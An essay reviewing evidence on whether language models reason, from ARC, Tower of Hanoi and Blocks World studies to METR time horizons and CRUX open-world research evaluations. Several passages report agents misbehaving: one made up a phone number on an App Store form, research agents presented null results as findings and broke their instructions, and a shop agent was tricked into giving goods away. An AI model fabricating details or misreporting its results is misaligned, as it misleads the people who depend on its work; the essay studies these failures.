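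Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, both with the usual digits and with each digit replaced by a symbol such as & or @. The puzzles were otherwise identical, but the model's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another when symbols were used. They suspect that the model had trained on so many of these puzzles that it relied on the digits. Unfamiliar strings of symbols may also be harder for a model to read. Shuffling the digits, so that 1 means red and 2 means blue, would help separate the two explanations.

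### Five uses of the same rule

We expect a person who understands a puzzle's rule to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five more uses of each rule. The model had to write a program that applies the rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. They ran five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The models got 63–89% of the ordinary answers right, but passed all five extra tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote by hand, the models passed all five on 1–8%.

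Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. Ordinary unreliability also contributes to it. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Most of those failures would therefore have shown up without any variety in the tests.

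The change in ranking is better evidence that the extra tests measure something new. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 by 72.9% to 63.4% on ordinary answers, but it passed all five extra tests on 20.6% of the puzzles, while Kimi did so on 38.6%. *PotARCin* shows that a correct grid is weak evidence of a flexible grasp of the rule. It does not show how far the models fall short of people, because it has no human results for the five tests and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

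### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple researchers published the best-known deflationary experiment of 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in June. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could be enlarged step by step, and a program checked every move. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

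The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

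*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was the quickest rebuttal. It first objected that a model can't write down a very long solution, because each move takes about ten tokens and most of the models could write at most 64,000. The table also shows the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

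| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | No errors at 99% per move | No errors at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With 15 disks, the answer is five times longer than the limit, so a failure there isn't evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching it. Lawsen also argues that the models deliberately cut their answers short, since one wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That might explain some of the short answers, but not the logs of the eight-disk puzzles, in which the first illegal move typically came after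 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

The last two columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models slip at a small, constant rate. That is enough to produce what looks like a sudden collapse, because a single wrong move fails the whole puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence against this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the puzzle with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so its slips seem to have become more frequent as the puzzles grew. The models also did no better when the prompt gave them the full algorithm to follow, though this suggests that they have trouble carrying out steps rather than finding a plan.

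Lawsen's most damaging point was that the original study counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution. The revised version of the study leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models were already failing with three pairs, often at the fourth of 11 moves, which neither length nor impossibility can explain. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later found that reasoning models could solve crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The two results are compatible because large crossings can be easier than small ones. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works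 for any number of pairs. The same follow-up found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen in training. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. The comparison is fair if the claim is about working through steps unaided, but much less fair if it is about what a model can get done, since people normally use models with tools.

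By November 2025 another team had a system that made more than a million moves without a mistake, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). For each move, the system asked fresh copies of a fairly small model, which saw only the current position, until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If p is 99%, using a single copy per move gives practically no chance of getting through a million moves, while requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one in three chance, and a lead of four gives about a 99% chance.

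Meyerson and colleagues showed that the failure to carry out long solutions was not a fundamental barrier for systems built from language models. They fixed the steps in advance, so their result doesn't show that a model can plan. *The Illusion of Thinking* now supports only a narrower finding, that reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in one go, even when given the instructions.

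### When the method matters

Defenders of AI can object that all these tests require machines to work as people do. A calculator doesn't multiply the way a schoolchild does, but we still trust its answers. Gemini's rule about colour numbers fitted the examples as well as the rule the puzzle's designers intended, and Beger and colleagues themselves don't call such rules incorrect.

The objection is right wherever someone can check each result before relying on it. If a proof passes a proof checker, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight or by trial and error. The same is true of a predicted protein structure that a laboratory then confirms. In these cases, a critic who insists on human-like reasoning is asking for something that was never claimed.

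When people have to trust answers they can't check, it matters how those answers were reached, because the method determines which new cases will go wrong. In one ConceptARC puzzle, about which shape lies at the bottom of a pile, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the area it spanned. That worked for every example and would have worked for the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid. Clever Hans had a worse form of the same weakness. His method worked well only when the person asking already knew the answer, so he couldn't have helped anyone who needed a sum done.

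Testing for a human-like method is also worthwhile when people have to work closely with a system. If a doctor and a model sort scans by different features, the doctor can't easily predict the model's mistakes, even if the model makes fewer than the doctor does. But a human-like method is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, so the better test is usually to change the cases as real use will change them and see whether the answers stay right. For the hospital's message sorter, that means testing short urgent messages, long routine ones, and messages with spelling mistakes.

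## Arguments from how the system works: "it only predicts the next word"

Some critics think tests are unnecessary because the way a language model works already shows that it can't understand or reason. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program", and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects similar lines from The Nation, The New Republic and other magazines. If the argument is sound, every impressive score must have an explanation other than understanding or reasoning, and no control experiment is needed to establish that.

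### The octopus and the parrot

The most careful version comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. Understanding a sentence is working out that intention from the words. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

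1. Meaning connects words to something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the connection.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar conversations, and A suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has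 no idea what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice, though Bender and Koller could reply that the web is full of advice about bears. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so a system without meaning would need to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, and its replies would eventually reveal that it didn't understand. They also point out that Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it. This is much weaker evidence about a program that trains on billions of pages than it is about children.

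One of Bender and Koller's replies to critics weakens the link between understanding and ability. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matched translations. Bender and Koller accepted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if it doesn't, a critic can't infer from a system's lack of understanding that it will translate badly.

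The following year, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues gave the argument its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. On this view, readers supply the coherence themselves, as ELIZA's users did. Experimental evidence at the time supported this. BERT, an early Google model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples. Much of the paper is about harm, such as prejudice that models pick up from their training text, and those warnings hold whether or not models understand anything.

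### What the training objective leaves open

The popular slogan relies on a shorter argument than the octopus one: developers train a model to predict the next word, so predicting words is all it does, so it doesn't reason. The first inference is weak because a training objective describes which outputs training rewarded, not which mechanisms the model developed to produce them. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favored animals that left offspring doesn't tell us which animals can count.

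Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model could get this right because it has seen the sentence thousands of times, or because it has learned a rule that also works for unfamiliar names. The training objective rewards both equally, so finding out which one the model is doing requires looking inside it or testing it on new cases.

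*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes before producing an output, contain information about whether its answer is correct. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) provides evidence that a model uses such information. In a model trained for one task, disabling as few as three attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, could stop it from checking its own answers. The researchers found similar components in DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. They don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and their task let the model check its answer against the prompt, whereas many tasks require general knowledge. Still, nobody could have predicted such a mechanism, or ruled it out, from the fact that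 the model outputs one word at a time.

The premise that models train only on text is also out of date. Reasoning models go through a further stage called reinforcement learning, whose basic steps *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its working before each answer.
2. A verifier scores the attempts. It may be a program that compares the answer with the correct one, a set of software tests, a proof checker or another trained model.
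3. Training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable.

When a program checks the model's answers, training rewards the model for being correct rather than for resembling existing text. The model still produces its answer one word at a time, as a person does when typing.

This stage also affects the octopus argument. In a parallel example, Bender and Koller imagined a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do, because nothing in the code shows that. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding", meaning some connection between the code and what it does. Reinforcement learning with software tests deliberately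 gives models this kind of connection, so by Bender and Koller's own reasoning, their conclusion no longer follows for code. It may still follow for words such as "coconut", though they allow that pictures or other data could supply some of the missing connection.

### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) makes the more testable claim that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely continuations from text they have seen rather than storing exact copies as a database does. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to face it had to think, while later candidates mostly showed whether they had practised on lists of interview questions.

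Kambhampati's group used Blocks World to separate planning from retrieval. In these problems, the solver moves stacked blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them. The group then disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects. The logic stayed the same, and standard planning programs had no trouble, but GPT-4's score collapsed, as we would expect if it relied on familiar wording.

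This argument is better than the slogan because it includes a specific mechanism and a result that would count against it. Two later studies found such results. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on small Blocks World problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new and much harder tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a program.

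| Test | System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 small problems | LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| 600 small problems | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8%, or 37.3% with random strings |
| 360 hard tasks | GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 360 hard tasks | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| 360 hard tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| 360 hard tasks | Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 65.0% | 65.0% |

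Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but after testing o1-preview they wrote that it seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". It still solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since beaten the best planning programs on tasks with ordinary names, and when random strings replaced those names, it solved only three fewer tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu.

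Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised task from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If recognition explained its success, its score should have dropped much further on the four kinds it never recognised, but it lost seven tasks in each group. This is strong evidence against the retrieval account of planning, at least for the best models. Weaker models still depend on names. GPT-5, for example, lost about a quarter of the tasks it had solved before they were disguised.

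Kambhampati wrote in his essay that extra training on planning problems would only turn a model's planning into retrieval. But if every ability that comes from training counts as retrieval, no result could refute the claim that the model is only retrieving, and the same claim would apply to a chess player who practises.

Bender has put the point more strongly. She told an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, the fortune-telling toy, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. Taken literally, this can't be right, because chance doesn't explain why GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 planning tasks when GPT-3.5 solved none. Bender may mean that nothing in the system is aimed at truth. That is a reasonable description of plain text prediction, but a poor one of training in which a verifier rewards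 correct answers.

A narrower criticism has held up better. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's written working its "thoughts". Training typically checks only the final answer, so it can reward working that contains mistakes or has little to do with the result. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", readers shouldn't assume that it has realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing the working improves the answers, but deny that users can rely on it as an explanation. This is a useful warning to anyone who trusts an answer because the steps look sensible.

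### Two ways to argue against a machine mind

Grzankowski and colleagues sort arguments against minds in language models into two strategies. The first is the robustness strategy. If a model really had some ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one such task should make us less confident that it has the ability. The disguised blocks are one example, and the transparent popcorn bag from the theory-of-mind dispute is another. Critics who use the second, the etiological strategy, explain the model's behaviour by how developers trained it or how it computes, and conclude that the behaviour is no evidence of a mind. The octopus and the next-word slogan are examples of this strategy.

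Grzankowski and colleagues object to the robustness strategy on the grounds that people also fail in strange ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle said that the mother had just died. We don't conclude from the Moses mistake that people can't reason, so the surgeon mistake doesn't show that models can't reason either.

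It is also unclear how different a new question must be to count as a fair test, or how closely a machine's state must resemble a human belief to count as one. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. That discomfort may be necessary for belief, or it may only accompany belief in humans.

These replies work well against a single odd mistake but less well against a systematic collapse such as GPT-4's on disguised blocks. Under the robustness strategy, we only have to lower our confidence, which was the right response to GPT-4's collapse.

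Etiological arguments come in two forms. In one, critics argue that we needn't attribute beliefs to a model because word prediction already explains its output. This works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs, and is better. Neurons can explain what people do, yet most of us don't conclude that people have no beliefs. "It predicts the next word" also fits any output after the fact, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do next. The hypothesis that a model can track what people believe is riskier and more informative, because it predicts success on new tasks and could turn out false.

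In the other form of the argument, critics claim that a model's history rules out its having a mind. Bender and Gebru argued that a language model can't take account of what its readers think, because nothing in its training involved communicating with anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model could learn to represent readers anyway, particularly when developers train it on human ratings of its replies. Critics would have to show that no such representation exists, which is hard. Other arguments of this form depend on disputed theories, such as the theory that only something with a body can feel pain.

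The etiological strategy has one good application, which Grzankowski and colleagues accept. Training text is full of people describing their feelings. That is plausibly the whole reason a chatbot can write such descriptions, so its reports of feelings are poor evidence that it feels anything.

Their own position, "modest inflationism", treats the everyday habit of saying that chatbots know or want things as evidence that they do, though further facts could overturn it. It allows these descriptions where they fit a minimal definition of knowing, wanting or believing. On one such definition, a model believes that a shop is closed if it has an internal state that represents the shop as closed and affects its behaviour as a belief would. Being conscious probably requires much more than having such a state.

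A deflationist can answer that the everyday habit is weak evidence, because people talked about ELIZA in the same way. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that ELIZA's users were wrong, but we know that from ELIZA's rules, so facts about how a system works can show that the habit is mistaken. A deflationist can also object that minimal definitions make it too easy to count as having beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that under a loose enough definition, even a chess computer would have beliefs, but they reply that a good minimal definition picks out a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary set of conditions. Even if they are right, a listener who hears that a chatbot "believes" something will usually assume far more than the definition includes. Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells a chatbot, although this doesn't make their arguments any worse.

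### The mathematics of 2026

Critics who use the slogan often predict that models can only recombine answers people have already found. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because they have no known answer to retrieve.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The same month, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann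 hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

These successes were part of a wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during that wave, which was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. djbinder also found that most of the AI results on the top 300 problems were not counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching long enough. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

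So the prediction is false. A critic can weaken the claim to say that the proofs recombine known definitions and techniques. Most human proofs do that too, and the weaker claim no longer identifies anything that a model can't do.

The results don't settle whether models understand language in Bender and Koller's sense, because a proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone connecting words to the things they refer to. The results also provide no evidence about consciousness.

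They are also weak evidence of reliability in other work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 99%, and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, a user who accepts the first attempt will be wrong 99 times out of 100. In 2024, Kambhampati recommended having a model propose solutions and a dependable outside program accept or reject them. He underestimated how good the proposals would become, but his advice about checking them still holds.

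### Three questions in one slogan

People who say that AI "only predicts the next word" may be answering any of three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that helps | What the slogan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a mind? | A theory of the mental state in question, and studies of the model's internal workings | A reason to discount what the model writes about its own feelings |
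| Can it do the task? | Tests on new cases, with controls | Almost nothing once there are good tests |
| Should people trust it with the task? | Error rates in real use, the cost of mistakes, and whether anyone can catch them | A reminder that fluent text may be false |

The journalist Jesse Singal and the writer Osita Nwanevu disagreed about whether AI's effect on jobs depends on whether it can think. Singal's *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* argues that it doesn't, because employers care whether a system completes tasks competently, not whether it is "actually thinking". Nwanevu replies that asking whether AI can think is also asking whether it can be "a tool for doctors or a doctor". That difference would certainly affect how many jobs disappear, but we can investigate it without defining thought, by checking whether a system identifies what a patient has left out and orders another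 test when one is needed. Singal's standard is more practical for judging ability, but competence at separate tasks isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should let the system work unsupervised.

A model can solve most planning problems and still be unreliable, even in a toy world. o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocks World problems. But when Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 problems so that they had no solution, it recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee that its plans were correct. It was therefore the better choice in 2024 for anyone who needed a dependable planner, whatever they thought about o1-preview's ability to reason.

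Bender and Gebru describe a case with worse consequences, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. A person who read Arabic could have caught the mistake at once. Bender and Gebru suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that uses it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The police would have needed an answer to that question even if the system usually understood Arabic.

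## From short, checkable tasks to long, open-ended work

A program can check a proof, a plan for moving blocks or a software repair within seconds. Most of AI's best results come from tasks like these, where an automatic score against a fixed criterion settles whether the system succeeded. A lot of paid work has no such criterion. A consultant studying a new market or a scientist choosing next year's experiments first has to decide what a good result would look like, and their colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

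Success at checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended work, partly because reinforcement learning needs a verifier, and developers have reliable verifiers for coding problems but not for research proposals. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attached a similar warning to its November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

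An automatic check can also miss much of what people care about. Kapoor and colleagues note that the software's maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent that can book a flight may score zero because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Small budgets can also hide what models can do. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on agents that wrote a working compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Hundreds of attempts at that price would be too expensive for any benchmark, so benchmarks mostly measure average performance with modest resources. Someone who wants early warning of a new ability needs to know the best a model can do with plenty of money and some help past incidental obstacles.

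### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress towards longer work is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software and research engineering, with a way to score each result.
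2. Time people with relevant expertise on the tasks, or estimate the time where nobody has done them.
3. Run the model on every task.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of forty-hour tasks. Its time horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the work takes a person, and the model itself may need ten minutes or two days. The figure also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, so it doesn't mean the model could cover half of a nurse's eight-hour shifts.

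In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

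The direction of this trend is not in serious doubt, but the individual figures are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. One reason for the uncertainty is that few people have done the longest tasks. The suite that METR (2026) revised in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Timing people on more long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

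The choice of tasks also affects these estimates. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast that extends the trend for several years will therefore depend heavily on which tasks METR included.

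METR has also started to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. These findings are consistent only if a model can clear the bar without producing designs that METR finds useful. They suggest that judgement is improving, though from a low level and on a scale much harder to interpret than hours.

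### What a 27-hour horizon says about reliability

Few employers would give unsupervised work to someone who fails half the time, and the horizon can shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Suppose every hour of work carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the result, like the constant chance of a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success then has a chance of 0.5 to the power t/27 of finishing a task of t hours. It completes a 27-hour task half the time and a 54-hour task a quarter of the time, but it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

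METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve rather than assuming a constant failure rate. The curve falls as the logarithm of task length rises, and its steepness depends on the data. The last column below shows such a curve for an invented model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Example of a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
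| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two columns agree at 50% and differ threefold at 99%, so nobody should quote a 99% horizon as a METR measurement. METR does publish horizons at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the top model on the chart in early 2026. Measuring horizons at much higher success rates would require far more data. To distinguish a 99% success rate from 97%, a tester needs hundreds of sound tasks of similar length, and in January METR's whole suite had 228 tasks of all lengths.

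An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Imagine two agents that each complete 80% of a firm's invoices correctly. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a fifth of the total. The other fails on a random fifth. The firm can use the first agent safely by giving those invoices to a person, but with the second it has to check every invoice.

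Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, co-written by several of them, that measured reliability separately from average accuracy. Agents had improved drastically in accuracy but much more slowly in reliability. The same experiments showed that models were still bad at identifying which of their attempts had succeeded. This makes them harder to supervise, since an agent that could detect its failures could ask for help.

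### Open-world evaluations and the app test

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting and people judge its work by studying the result and the logs. The task would typically take a person days or weeks. Testers may step in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, as long as they report it. Such a test covers only one or a few tasks, so testers can't use it to estimate a success rate, but it can show that something is possible or where an agent goes wrong.

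Early attempts at long, open-ended work had mixed results. Hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spent a week building a web browser with more than a million lines of code. It could show simple websites but was far from ready for the public. A Claude agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office lost nearly all its revenue through bad planning, made-up facts and excessive discounts. A follow-up with newer models went better, with a profit reported each week, but staff at the Wall Street Journal still tricked the agent into giving everything away.

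In 2026, 17 researchers started CRUX, a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team kept the programming easy because they wanted to test the rest of the process, such as signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review. The agent succeeded, but it lost track of where the right login details were stored and made up a phone number for the review form. A person had to step in for one of these two errors.

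The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. A reader who saw only the total would overestimate the cost of doing this again by a factor of up to 40. The team warned Apple a month before publishing because spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

This one success refutes the claim that agents can't get a product through a real organisation's procedures. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and the app was deliberately simple.

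### The shadow evaluations

Research is harder to judge than an app, because no store approves or rejects it. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which papers they were. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 passed a workshop's acceptance threshold. But such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

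Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used another method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in a later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't find the answer online or in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

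They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. "Personas" studies how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. "TabPFN" looks for a way to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments, and full web access. It could also start other agents and have several AI tools review its drafts.

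| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought the agents' opening ideas were sensible and similar to their own. But the agents' later work had five recurring failures, which are recorded in the logs.

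| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the lack of an effect as a finding |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism from the AI reviewers with caveats and narrower claims instead of better experiments |
| Little backtracking | In the TabPFN run, dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one in the 100-odd hours left |
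| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the model credits unspent, and in one case declared the work finished seven hours early |
| Instruction drift | Broke the limits on length and ignored rules about how long to explore |

In the Personas run, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours.

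The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case AI reviewers could serve as verifiers for reinforcement learning. They admit they can't tell whether this is so, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Running the same reviewer on the two human-written papers would be an obvious control.

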